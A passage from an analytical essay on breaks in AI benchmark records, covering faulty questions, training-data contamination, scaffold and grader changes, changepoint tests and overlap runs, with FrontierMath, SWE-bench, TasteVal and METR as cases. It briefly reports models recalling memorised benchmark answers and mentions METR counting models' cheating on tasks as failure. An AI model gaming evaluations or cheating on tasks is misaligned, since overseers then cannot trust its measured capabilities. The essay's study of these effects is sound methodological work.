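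This is a proportional break, like a rain gauge missing a tenth of the rain. An analyst who knows the share of faulty questions can recover the true scores by dividing the old ones by 0.9. Adding a constant doesn't work, even in logits, because the weaker model needs a correction of 0.15 logits and the stronger one needs 0.75. The corrections differ because no model could score above 90% on the faulty benchmark.

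SWE-bench Pro has faults in both directions. If a fraction b of the questions reject every answer and a fraction a accept every answer, a model with a true success rate of p will score

observed score = a + (1 − a − b)p

| True score | 10% reject everything | 10% accept everything | 10% of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 37% | 34% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 91% | 82% |

*Scores on a benchmark with faulty questions.*

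In the last column, the two kinds of fault cancel out only for a model at 50%. The gap between the weakest and strongest models shrinks from 60 points to 48, so a benchmark can give roughly the right average score and still understate progress by a fifth.

Real faults are more complicated, because a strict test may still accept some correct answers and the faulty questions may be unusually hard. But even the simple case shows how a repair can distort a trend. If four successive models have true scores of 30, 50, 70 and 90%, and after the second model is tested the maintainers remove the questions that reject every answer, the recorded scores will be 27, 45, 70 and 90%. Each model improved on the last by 20 points, but the record shows a gain of 25 points at the repair.

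### FrontierMath before and after its correction

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of difficult original mathematics problems in four tiers. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the edition released on 12 June corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the ranking of models stayed similar but scores rose for all of them. This suggests that most of the errors had caused graders to reject correct answers.

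The scores for the same model before and after the correction are second-hand. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35.4% on the old version of Tier 4, the hardest set, and 72.5% on the new one. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a new-version score of about 75%.

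The known errors could explain most of this increase. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a true score of 72.5% would have appeared as about 45%. The remaining difference of nearly ten points could be due to chance, since the tier has so few problems, or to different settings in the two runs.

For GPT-5.5 Pro, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported OpenAI's figure of 39.6% on the old Tier 4 in April, and Digital Applied gives 78.0% on the new one. Both models' scores roughly doubled, rising by 37 or 38 points. The two models started too close together to show whether the correction multiplied their scores or added a constant. Finding out would require testing a much weaker model on both editions.

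In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new Tier 4. A chart that combined this with GPT-5.5 Pro's April score on the old edition would show the frontier rising by 48 points in two months. On the new edition alone, the two models are about ten points apart.

Marking old answers again can't always correct a score. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two earlier corrections, both in January 2026. In the first, the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI marked the stored answers again and gave credit to five versions of OpenAI's models that had solved the problem. In the second, the problem contained a mistake, so the models had answered a different question from the one the grader was marking. Epoch AI had to rerun that problem, and did so only for models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Two of them solved the corrected version.

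A corrected problem can be easier or harder than the original, and removing problems changes the mix of topics and difficulty. New editions may also introduce new settings. Replacement benchmarks usually change even more, as when MMLU-Pro replaced the general-knowledge test MMLU or METR revised its task suite.

### Answers that leak into training data

A benchmark can stay the same while more of its answers appear on the internet, much as a thermometer at Fort Collins stayed the same while the town grew around it. People publish solutions, discuss them and copy them into other datasets. Developers train each new generation of models on more recent data, so later models have had more chances to see the answers.

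Suppose four generations of models can solve 40, 50, 60 and 70% of a benchmark's questions without having seen the answers. None of the answers has leaked into the first generation's training data, but 10, 20 and 30% have leaked into the data of the next three. If each model gets every leaked question right and solves the rest at the same rate as it would without leaks, the scores will be 40, 55, 68 and 79%. The record rises by 39 points instead of 30, with no sudden step that a test could detect. The gains are 15, 13 and 11 points, so progress seems to be slowing although its true pace is constant.

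OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that models had seen some of its problems and answers. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's ID. The audit does not show how much this exposure raised the models' scores.

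GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which gives a rough idea of how much contamination raised its score. Together they are worth 6.2 points. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The true effect could be smaller, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the problems by luck or good inference, or larger, because exposure may also have helped it with ordinary problems.

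The example also shows how contamination can interact with faulty tests. If a test rejects any solution that lacks a detail the task doesn't state, a model that memorized the detail in training has an advantage over one that is equally good at programming but didn't memorize it. Fixing the test also removes some of that advantage.

### Problems that developers haven't seen

The most direct way to estimate contamination is to compare scores on exposed questions with scores on similar questions the developer has never had. FrontierMath allows a limited version of this comparison. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, along with their solutions. Only Epoch AI has the other 20. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 290 private problems but the solutions to only 237.

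| Model and tier | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

*Scores on the old edition of FrontierMath, from two Epoch AI newsletters.*

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and the other two from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should have done better on the problems that OpenAI had, but on Tier 4 they did much worse on those problems. GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on them in Tiers 1–3, but Epoch AI found neither of that model's differences statistically significant.

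The comparison is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, a rough calculation puts the advantage on Tiers 1–3 between −5 and 25 points. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, or fewer of them may have contained the errors that Epoch AI later corrected. Testing another developer's models on the same two groups would help, because if they also did better on the held-out problems, the gap would have little to do with OpenAI's access.

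Even a perfect comparison of this kind would detect only leaks through OpenAI's privileged access, and models can also find useful material elsewhere. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

Epoch AI plans a different approach for FrontierMath Erdős, a public set of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model whose training data ends before then can't have learned a solution. For later models, Epoch AI proposes to leave out every problem that somebody solved before the model's training cutoff and to compare all the models on the rest. This would be fair to each model, but it requires accurate cutoff dates. The benchmark will also shrink with each generation, making the comparison less precise, and will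 probably get harder, because people tend to solve the easier problems first.

### Training towards the test

Unlike a thermometer, a benchmark can change what it measures, because developers can respond to it. SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model announcements, and OpenAI used progress in this area to track dangerous capabilities. A developer that wants a better score can train its models on thousands of similar repair tasks without using any of the benchmark's own questions. The models get better at such tasks, but perhaps not at other software work. New questions of the same type won't reveal whether the improvement is this narrow, because the models will do well on those too.

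AI judges could become targets in the same way. Zhang and Yang tested for this by revising texts against a judge for six rounds and found no moderate or large gains specific to that judge. This is only limited reassurance, because six rounds of revision is much weaker optimization than training a model against the judge.

This makes corrections less durable than in climatology, where publishing the difference between two side-by-side thermometers doesn't change it. Once developers know about a new benchmark edition or grader, they can train for it. A conversion between the two editions of FrontierMath that works for models from early 2026 may therefore fail for models trained after the June release.

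## Can a measurement break be told from a real jump in capability?

When a benchmark record suddenly rises, an analyst must work out whether the models or the measurements changed. Climatologists check a jump in one station's record against neighbouring stations, and evaluators could try the same with benchmarks. The argument for this is by analogy, but published studies do show how similar benchmarks are and how often tests for sudden changes raise false alarms.

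### Benchmarks as weather stations

In AI evaluation, a station corresponds to one benchmark run under one protocol, with a fixed scaffold, budget and grader. Its neighbours are other benchmarks run on the same models, and the regional climate is the general capability that raises a model's scores on all of them. Subtracting one benchmark's logit scores from another's for each model should cancel the shared capability, leaving the difference in difficulty, any measurement changes and noise.

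Models' scores on different benchmarks are closely related. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, one capability number per model accounted for 81% of the variation between models on average. This probably overstates how useful other benchmarks are for detecting a break in one of them, because newer models are better at almost everything and any two rising series are correlated. Evaluators could avoid this problem, as climatologists do, by correlating the changes in scores from one model to the next.

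The records are sparse, though, with those 1,324 scores covering only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. When Ho and colleagues compared the benchmarks with METR's time horizons, 20 of the 38 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data. The pairwise algorithm needs 24 months of data on each side of a break to estimate its size. A weather station supplies twelve monthly averages a year, but many benchmarks don't have enough comparable scores in total to meet that requirement.

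Scores also arrive irregularly, and each has two dates, the model's release date and the test date. Progress charts order models by release date, but a new scaffold applies to all tests run after it is introduced, including tests of older models. An analyst looking for measurement breaks should therefore sort scores by test date. If a record gives only release dates, a sharp break may look gradual.

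More seriously, benchmarks may measure different skills, whereas neighbouring stations measure the same weather. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. If the first six models in a record came from Google and the next four from Anthropic, subtracting the GeoBench scores from the SWE-bench scores would show a step after the sixth model, even though neither benchmark had changed.

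The same improvement in capability also raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. If a new generation of models gains 1.5 logits on one test and 1.0 on another, subtraction leaves half a logit of real progress in the difference series, where it looks like a measurement break. The analyst can rescale one of the benchmarks first, but has to estimate the ratio from models tested before the suspected break, and there may be only a few of those.

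### Ten models and two benchmarks

The following invented example avoids these problems by assuming that both benchmarks measure the same skill and respond to it equally. The evaluators of benchmark A replaced their scaffold after testing model 6, while benchmark B stayed the same. Real capability jumped between model 4 and model 5.

| Model | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.3 | 0.3 |
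| 2 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean, models 1–6 | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0.20 |
| Mean, models 7–10 | 1.58 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

*Invented scores in logits. Benchmark A has a new scaffold from model 7 onwards.*

Applying Alexandersson's test to A and B separately shows why the subtraction matters. For B, T peaks at 8.1 after model 4, well above the threshold of about 5.7 for ten values. That step is real, and correcting it would erase progress. For A, T peaks at 7.5 after model 5, where nothing special happened. The best single step falls between the real jump one model earlier and the new scaffold one model later.

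In the difference series, T peaks at 8.3 for the split after model 6, compared with 6.3 and 5.3 for the splits on either side. The average difference rises from 0.2 to 0.9 logits across that split, so the new scaffold seems to have added about 0.7 logits. The jump at model 5 raised both scores, so it doesn't appear in the difference series. Without a correction, a straight line fitted to A's scores rises by 0.36 logits per model, compared with 0.26 for B's.

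As with two stations, we can't tell from the difference series alone which benchmark changed. A stricter grader on B from model 7 onwards could have produced the same differences, in which case A's faster rise would be accurate. A third benchmark or a changelog could settle that. It is harder to rule out that developers began training their models on A's kind of task at model 7. The extra 0.7 logits would then be real progress in one skill, and subtracting them would be a mistake.

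### When the model and the instrument change together

Suppose the evaluators had introduced the new scaffold at model 5 instead, just as the models improved. Let g be the real jump between models 4 and 5, and s the shift from the new scaffold. Then

score up to model 4 = earlier trend + noise

score from model 5 = earlier trend + g + s + noise

The scores depend only on the sum g + s. A jump of 1.0 with a shift of 0.2 predicts the same record as a jump of 0.2 with a shift of 1.0, so no statistic calculated from the scores can favour one explanation over the other. Testing more models before and after the change would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not show how to divide it.

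A second benchmark helps separate a measurement break from a capability gain only if the measurement change did not affect it. If scores on benchmark A rise by g + s(A) and those on benchmark B by g + s(B), where g is the real gain and s is the shift caused by the measurement change, the difference between the two series shows a step of s(A) − s(B). That step equals s(A) if B's measurement did not change. If the change raised both scores equally, there is no step, and the analyst will count the whole shared shift as capability. Adding thirty more benchmarks with the same shift would make this incorrect estimate look more certain.

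Analysts can tell a measurement break from a real jump in capability by using evidence from outside the record, for instance by testing an old model under the new set-up. Assuming that capability always grows smoothly, and so attributing every sudden change in scores to measurement, rules out real jumps in advance.

Something close to this happened in late 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September. Developers train such models to work through a problem at length before answering, which takes many more tokens. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Comparing benchmarks can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the computation used per answer, because both changed in the same models and on many benchmarks at once.

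Even a complete set of reruns might not give a single answer for how much of a rise came from the change in measurement. Suppose a larger token budget raises an old model from 0 to 0.2 logits and a new model from 0.3 to 1.2. The total rise, from the old model with the small budget to the new model with the large one, is 1.2 logits. The budget adds 0.2 if we measure its effect on the old model and 0.9 if we measure it on the new one, because 0.7 logits of the gain appear only when the two changes are combined. These numbers are invented, but McFadyen and colleagues did find that older models tend to stop benefiting from extra tokens sooner.

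Measuring how much model improvement from training has sped up requires choosing a budget first, and two reasonable choices could give very different answers.

### How tests for a break go wrong

Many mistaken claims about breaks come from the choice of test. *Good Practices and Common Pitfalls in Climate Time Series Changepoint Techniques* (Lund, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2023) describes three common errors, all easy to make with AI records.

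One mistake is to choose the date after seeing the data and then test it as if it had been known in advance. For ten values, this means using a threshold of 3.6 for Alexandersson's T instead of 5.7. Lund and colleagues name several published climate studies whose thresholds were too low. The AI equivalent is to see a chart bend near a famous release and then test for a break only at that release.

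Another error is to ignore an existing trend. Ten scores that rise by the same amount each time contain no break, yet the test statistic T reaches 6.8 at the midpoint because the later half is higher than the earlier half. Most AI scores rise over time, so a test for a change of level will find a break in nearly every record.

The third error is ignoring autocorrelation. Successive models from one developer share data and training methods, so if one scores above the trend, the next may well do so too. A run of such models can look like a shift to a new level.

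Temperatures in central England from 1900 to 2020 show how much these assumptions matter. When Lund and colleagues assumed independent years and no trend, they found a jump in 1988 with a p-value of at most about one in a million. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no jump. Allowing for autocorrelation raised the p-value to 0.31, so the jump was no longer significant. Adding a steady warming trend lowered it to 0.039, which made the jump significant again. They prefer this last version because it includes both autocorrelation and a trend.

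Claims that AI progress has sped up usually concern a change in the slope of a trend line, but a one-off step in its level can look like a change in slope. If the step falls inside the later part of the record, a line fitted to that part will be too steep by the same 6f(1−f)δ/T as before, where T is now the length of the later part. Progress then appears to have sped up lastingly, although it returned to its old rate straight after the step.

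### April 2024 in Epoch AI's index

Ho and colleagues looked for such a change in the capability scores of frontier models. They fitted a line with one change of slope and estimated the date of that change from the data. In the best fit, the slope rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just below the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration.

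Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated records. It usually detected a real doubling within two or three months, but in simulations without any acceleration, it falsely reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If an acceleration had a prior probability of 50% and the test never missed one, an alarm would raise that probability only to 72% at the average false-alarm rate. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

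Their simulations had steady progress plus random noise, with no new scaffolds or budgets. The 38% therefore includes only false alarms due to chance, and measurement changes could add more.

The real data had several possible sources of such changes. Epoch AI ran a few benchmarks itself with consistent set-ups, but most scores came from other sources, generally with different scaffolds for different models. When a model had scores under several settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. That could favour reasoning models, which often come with several effort levels and so get more chances at a high score. But Ho and colleagues also left out SWE-bench Verified entries with specialised scaffolds, which removes one likely cause of a false rise.

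They also checked whether developers had tuned their models to well-known tests. Capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks with scores published by a major developer than on others, but the difference was not statistically significant. An effect of that size would not explain the whole change in slope.

A one-off gain from reasoning models might explain why the later line is steeper. Its slope is higher by about 0.34 units a year, and it covers roughly 17 months up to GPT-5. If the lines were fitted separately, a single step of about 0.3 units near the end of 2024 would be enough to produce that difference. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 (1.97) and o1 at high effort (2.28) is about that size. The bend could still appear in April, before the step, because a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to start rising early.

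The evidence therefore fits either a lasting increase in the rate of progress or a single large gain, and an unknown part of that gain came from longer answers rather than better training. Ho and colleagues point out that METR had found a similar acceleration in time horizons in 2024, from a doubling every seven months to one every four. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's early evidence for this rested on only six data points. The two records also share many models and the same switch to reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

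Epoch AI's later *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes more care over the choice of curve and data, fitting eight curves to each dataset and selecting the data points in four ways. One of these interpolates between successive record-holders, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. This protects against some timing effects, but a shared measurement break would remain in all four versions.

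### A break at GPT-5.2

The next claim comes from a more controlled experiment, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The model under test proposes the experiments, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best human expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

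The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and every 3.0 months after that. To test for a break, Jaffe and Sherburn compared a single straight line with two separate lines, one on each side of a possible date:

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(n − 4)]

S₁ is the squared error of the single line, S₂ is the squared error of the two lines together, and n is the number of models, here 17. A large F means the second line improves the fit by much more than chance would. They calculated F for every release date that left at least three models on each side and took the highest value, called sup-F, which was 26.5. They then repeated the search on 3,000 simulated series without a break, and fewer than one in a thousand reached that value.

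This procedure allows for both the trend and the choice of date. The date is uncertain, since resampling the data gave GPT-5.2 as the best breakpoint in 48% of the samples and GPT-5.4 in 20%. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the 95% interval for the later doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months. A possible weakness is that the simulated series came from resampling the errors around the single line, which normally treats them as independent. The errors may be autocorrelated, because several of the models are successive versions of Claude Opus. But the test statistic of 26.5 is so high that a moderate correction for autocorrelation would probably not remove the break.

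A change of instrument partway through the record can't explain the result either. Every run used Opus 4.8 to write the code, so even the tests of GPT-4 must have taken place in 2026. The tasks are unpublished, which limits contamination.

However, the settings differ between older and newer models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o used a simpler scaffold. All the reasoning models except GPT-5.2 ran at their highest available effort, but newer models tend to offer higher settings. o1, o3 and GPT-5 ran at "high", while most models after GPT-5.2 ran at "xhigh" or "max". Effort makes a large difference. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum.

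Differences in settings are probably not enough to explain the acceleration. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30 in a little over nine months. Even if the settings accounted for a gain as large as the one from low to maximum effort, the remaining growth would be a doubling about every five months.

The choice of measure raises more doubt. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the same runs by how good the final result was, regardless of how much computing it took. On this measure, sup-F was only 7.2 (p = 0.12), and a single trend, doubling every 14.6 months, described the whole period.

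Flat learning curves may explain the discrepancy. Suppose neither the expert nor the model improves much after 20 hours. A model that finishes just below the expert gets a multiplier of about 0.5, because the expert reached the model's final score in half the time, while one that finishes just above the expert gets about 2. A tiny improvement in final score can therefore quadruple the multiplier when a model is close to human level, as the recent models are. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5, the final-score measure rose by about a quarter, from 0.92 to 1.14, and the compute multiplier nearly quadrupled, from 0.59 to 2.30.

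Computing time is expensive, so a research laboratory benefits from reaching the same result in half the time. But the break doesn't show that the models' results suddenly began to improve faster.

Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of time, which is similar to comparing a weather station with its neighbours. The break at GPT-5.2 remained, with a sup-F of 14.5. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before the break and every 4.6 after it. Faster progress in general capability would have raised both measures and left their relationship unchanged. The extra acceleration must therefore come from something specific to this test, such as a real improvement in experimental skill or the way the multiplier's scale stretches near human level.

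### Anthropic's faster year

The third claim rests mostly on data that outsiders can't see. Anthropic gave METR access to internal measurements and staff, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Its central figure, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

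METR gives a less precise overall estimate. The newsletter thezvi quotes it as saying that progress is likely around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. That earlier period begins at about the same time as the faster line in Epoch AI's index, so METR may be comparing the past year with a period that was already unusually fast.

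A single step could explain the 1.9. Over a record about one year long, the excess above the earlier rate is 0.9 years of earlier progress. A step in the middle of the record adds 1.5 times its own size to the annual rate, so a one-off gain worth 0.6 years, or about seven months, would be enough. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's public models could fit this pattern, with a jump at Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026 and an unchanged rate otherwise.

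The unreleased models are evidence against the single-step explanation, in which progress jumped at Mythos and then returned to its old rate. If that were right, these models should lie on a line parallel to the old trend. The Indian Express describes three of them, whose training ended between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, including the unreleased models rules out a single step and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. This kind of evidence can distinguish a step from a change of pace, but here it covers only a few models from one company over a few months.

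It doesn't rule out a measurement change that grew over the same period. Anthropic may have given its newest models better scaffolds or larger budgets, or a growing share of their scores may depend on recent, very hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues warn that their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks while few models do well on them, so a model that then scores highly could receive too much credit until more results come in. Anthropic's index may have the same weakness.

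The redactions make these possibilities hard to check. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defends them by saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

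METR did have other evidence. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and its interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling of speed. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. A new benchmark scaffold wouldn't directly change those answers. But people often judge their own productivity poorly, and METR found the reports hard to interpret.

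TasteVal offers some independent support, because it uses different tasks and also finds a change in late 2025. But more than half of its models from GPT-5.2 onwards are Claude models, so the two studies partly cover the same systems. If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled, though, it is a little surprising that TasteVal's final scores show no clear break.

### One record, several curves

All three claims compare a slower line with a faster one, but other shapes may fit the same data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve whose growth speeds up until an inflection point, then slows and levels off. The paper puts the inflection at 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow.

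They also proposed a model with two components, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Each follows its own sigmoid, and the two multiply:

time horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. In Ge and colleagues' fit, the base component reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning component in June 2026. They also prove that, in a simplified version, a series of such technologies can produce growth that looks exponential until the last one levels off. On this account, reasoning kept the curve rising while the older source of progress ran out, so late 2024 was neither a measurement break nor the start of permanently faster progress.

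The simple sigmoid's mean squared error of 27 can't be fairly compared with the 340 for METR's exponential curve, because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the time horizon itself, which gives the few longest horizons the most weight. METR minimised errors in its logarithm, which gives a doubling from one minute to two the same weight as a doubling from one hour to two. The two-component model with exponential curves had an error of 2,875, even though it includes METR's curve as a special case and so should be able to fit at least as well. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to AI models' success rates on individual tasks, not to the time horizons used for the comparison. They acknowledge that such comparisons are not like for like, and present their curve as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

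More recent results test the curve better than its fit to old ones does. The ceiling of a simple sigmoid is twice its height at the inflection point, and in June 2025 the leading models had time horizons of around two hours or less, so the curve levels off at no more than about four hours. A year later, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a lower bound of 5 hours, even when cheating counted as failure. This is strong evidence against the simple sigmoid, but not against the two-component version, which levels off later. However, METR had revised its task set in the meantime, so the comparison depends on how time horizons measured on the old and new sets relate.

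## How is the size of a break estimated and removed?

Comparing benchmarks gives only an indirect estimate of how much a new set-up changed the scores. Unlike climatologists, evaluators can often go back and measure the change directly by retesting old models under the new set-up.

The opportunity doesn't last, because developers withdraw old models and some providers replace a model's weights under the same name. Even a model that is still available may not work with the new scaffold. If the scaffold requires formal tool calls and the model never learned to make them, its score will collapse, and the drop doesn't measure the scaffold's effect on newer models.

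Open-weight models are the most durable choice because anyone can keep a copy. Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of them repeatedly, but none of the 35 open-weight models in his audit has a METR time horizon.

If only the grader has changed, stored answers are enough to estimate the break. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a study of automatically built benchmarks, had not kept the code its agents wrote, so testing alternative graders meant running the models again on different tasks, with a newer scaffold. In two of the comparisons between models, the results differed on only 3 and 7 of the 52 usable tasks, too few to settle the question.

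### Five models under two scaffolds

An overlap run tests the same models under the old and the new set-up. These models, called anchor models, link the two scales. In the earlier invented example, the evaluators of benchmark A replaced their scaffold after testing model 6. Suppose they now rerun the first six models under the new scaffold, except model 3, which its developer has withdrawn.

| Anchor model | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Difference |
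|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Mean | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

*Invented scores on benchmark A, in logits.*

The estimated offset is the average difference, 0.7 logits. The five differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the standard error of the offset is 0.1/√5, or 0.045. With so few models, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, from 0.58 to 0.82.

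The comparison with benchmark B also gave 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.07. But that estimate assumed that B was measured the same way throughout and that developers did not start training for A's kind of task. The overlap run needs neither assumption, because it compares each model with itself on the same tasks.

To correct the record, the evaluators replace the five old scores with the new ones and add 0.7 to model 3's score, which rises from −0.7 to 0.0. A line fitted to the corrected record rises by 0.26 logits per model instead of 0.36. This matches the rate on benchmark B, which is evidence for the correction because B was not used to make it.

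Model 3's converted score is less certain than the offset because the differences vary between models, and model 3 might have gained 0.6 or 0.8. Allowing for this variation as well as the error in the average gives a 95% interval of about ±0.3 logits. The interval could be much wider in real data, judging by how differently models responded to a change of scaffold in Starace's tests.

### When the new scale is stretched

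A constant offset assumes that the new set-up raises strong and weak models equally. A link function, the formula that converts old scores into new ones, can relax this assumption:

g(new) = α + β·g(old) + error

Here g is the scale on which the analyst compares scores, such as logits. If β is 1, every model moves by the same amount, α, and adding a constant removes the break. If β is 1.2, two models that were 1 logit apart under the old set-up are 1.2 logits apart under the new one. A trend of 1 logit a year therefore becomes 1.2 logits a year, and adding a constant cannot undo that change.

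*Benchmark Factory* found that switching to a grader from another developer changed the level of the scores but not the order of the models. Agreement about the order doesn't show that β is 1, because any positive β preserves the order.

For the five anchor models, least squares gives a β of 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.30. So although the overlap run measured the average shift quite precisely, it could easily have missed a 20% stretch.

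This uncertainty matters most outside the range of the anchors. Models 9 and 10 scored 1.8 under the new scaffold, while the best anchor scored 1.3. Subtracting 0.7 to convert their scores to the old scale gives 1.1, but the interval for β allows anything from about 0.8 to 1.5. Converting the older scores to the new scale, as climatologists do, avoids the problem in this case, because model 3's old score lies between those of two anchors. If evaluators want to use the old scale, they should run some of the newest models under the old scaffold too.

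Least squares also introduces a bias here, because it treats the old scores as exact, and random errors in them make the fitted line too flat. Suppose the true β is 1 and each old score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The estimated β will be about 0.8 if the anchors' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, and about 0.99 if they have a standard deviation of 1 logit. Costa acknowledges this weakness in his own estimates and says a method that allows for errors in both sets of scores would be better, if comparable uncertainties were available for both.

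### Two links from published scores

Costa fitted this kind of link to two real changes. Seven models had time horizons from both METR's first task suite (Time Horizon 1.0) and its second (1.1). He estimated a β of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out each model in turn gave values between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result doesn't depend on any single model.

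On this estimate, a model whose time horizon was twice another's on the first suite would have one about 2.3 times as long on the second. A doubling time of six months on the old scale would become five months on the new one, though METR's own before-and-after figures are a better guide to how its published trend changed. The lower end of Costa's interval is close to 1, so the evidence for a stretch is only moderate.

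His other link is between MMLU and its harder replacement, MMLU-Pro, and uses six models. The result depends on the scale:

| Scale for both sets of scores | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit | 1.043 |
| Percentage | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

*Slope of the link from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, from Costa. The probit is similar to the logit but uses the normal distribution.*

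An example shows how the same scores can produce such different slopes. Suppose a new test is harder by exactly 1 logit for every model. A model that scored 70% on the old test will score 46% on the new one, and a model that scored 85% will score 68%. The gap between them grows from 15 points to about 21, so β is 1.4 in percentages, about 2.0 in the logarithms of the percentages, and exactly 1 in logits.

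Costa's results fit this pattern, but they don't prove that a constant correction in logits is right. The 95% interval for the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the scale could still be substantially stretched or compressed. The two tests also differ in their questions, answer options and reasoning demands, so a model could improve on one much more than on the other. Costa therefore treats this link as a test of the assumptions rather than a way to convert scores.

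An analyst should choose the scale before fitting the link. Trying several scales and keeping the one that gives a slope nearest 1 would make a constant offset look better supported than it is.

### How many anchor models are enough?

Costa also calculated the statistical power of links of this size, meaning the chance of detecting a β that differs from 1 by a given amount. By convention, researchers often aim for 80% power.

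| Link | Anchor models | Departure detectable with 80% power | Power at the observed β | Anchors needed to detect a 10% departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first to second suite | 7 | 25% | 63% | 31 |
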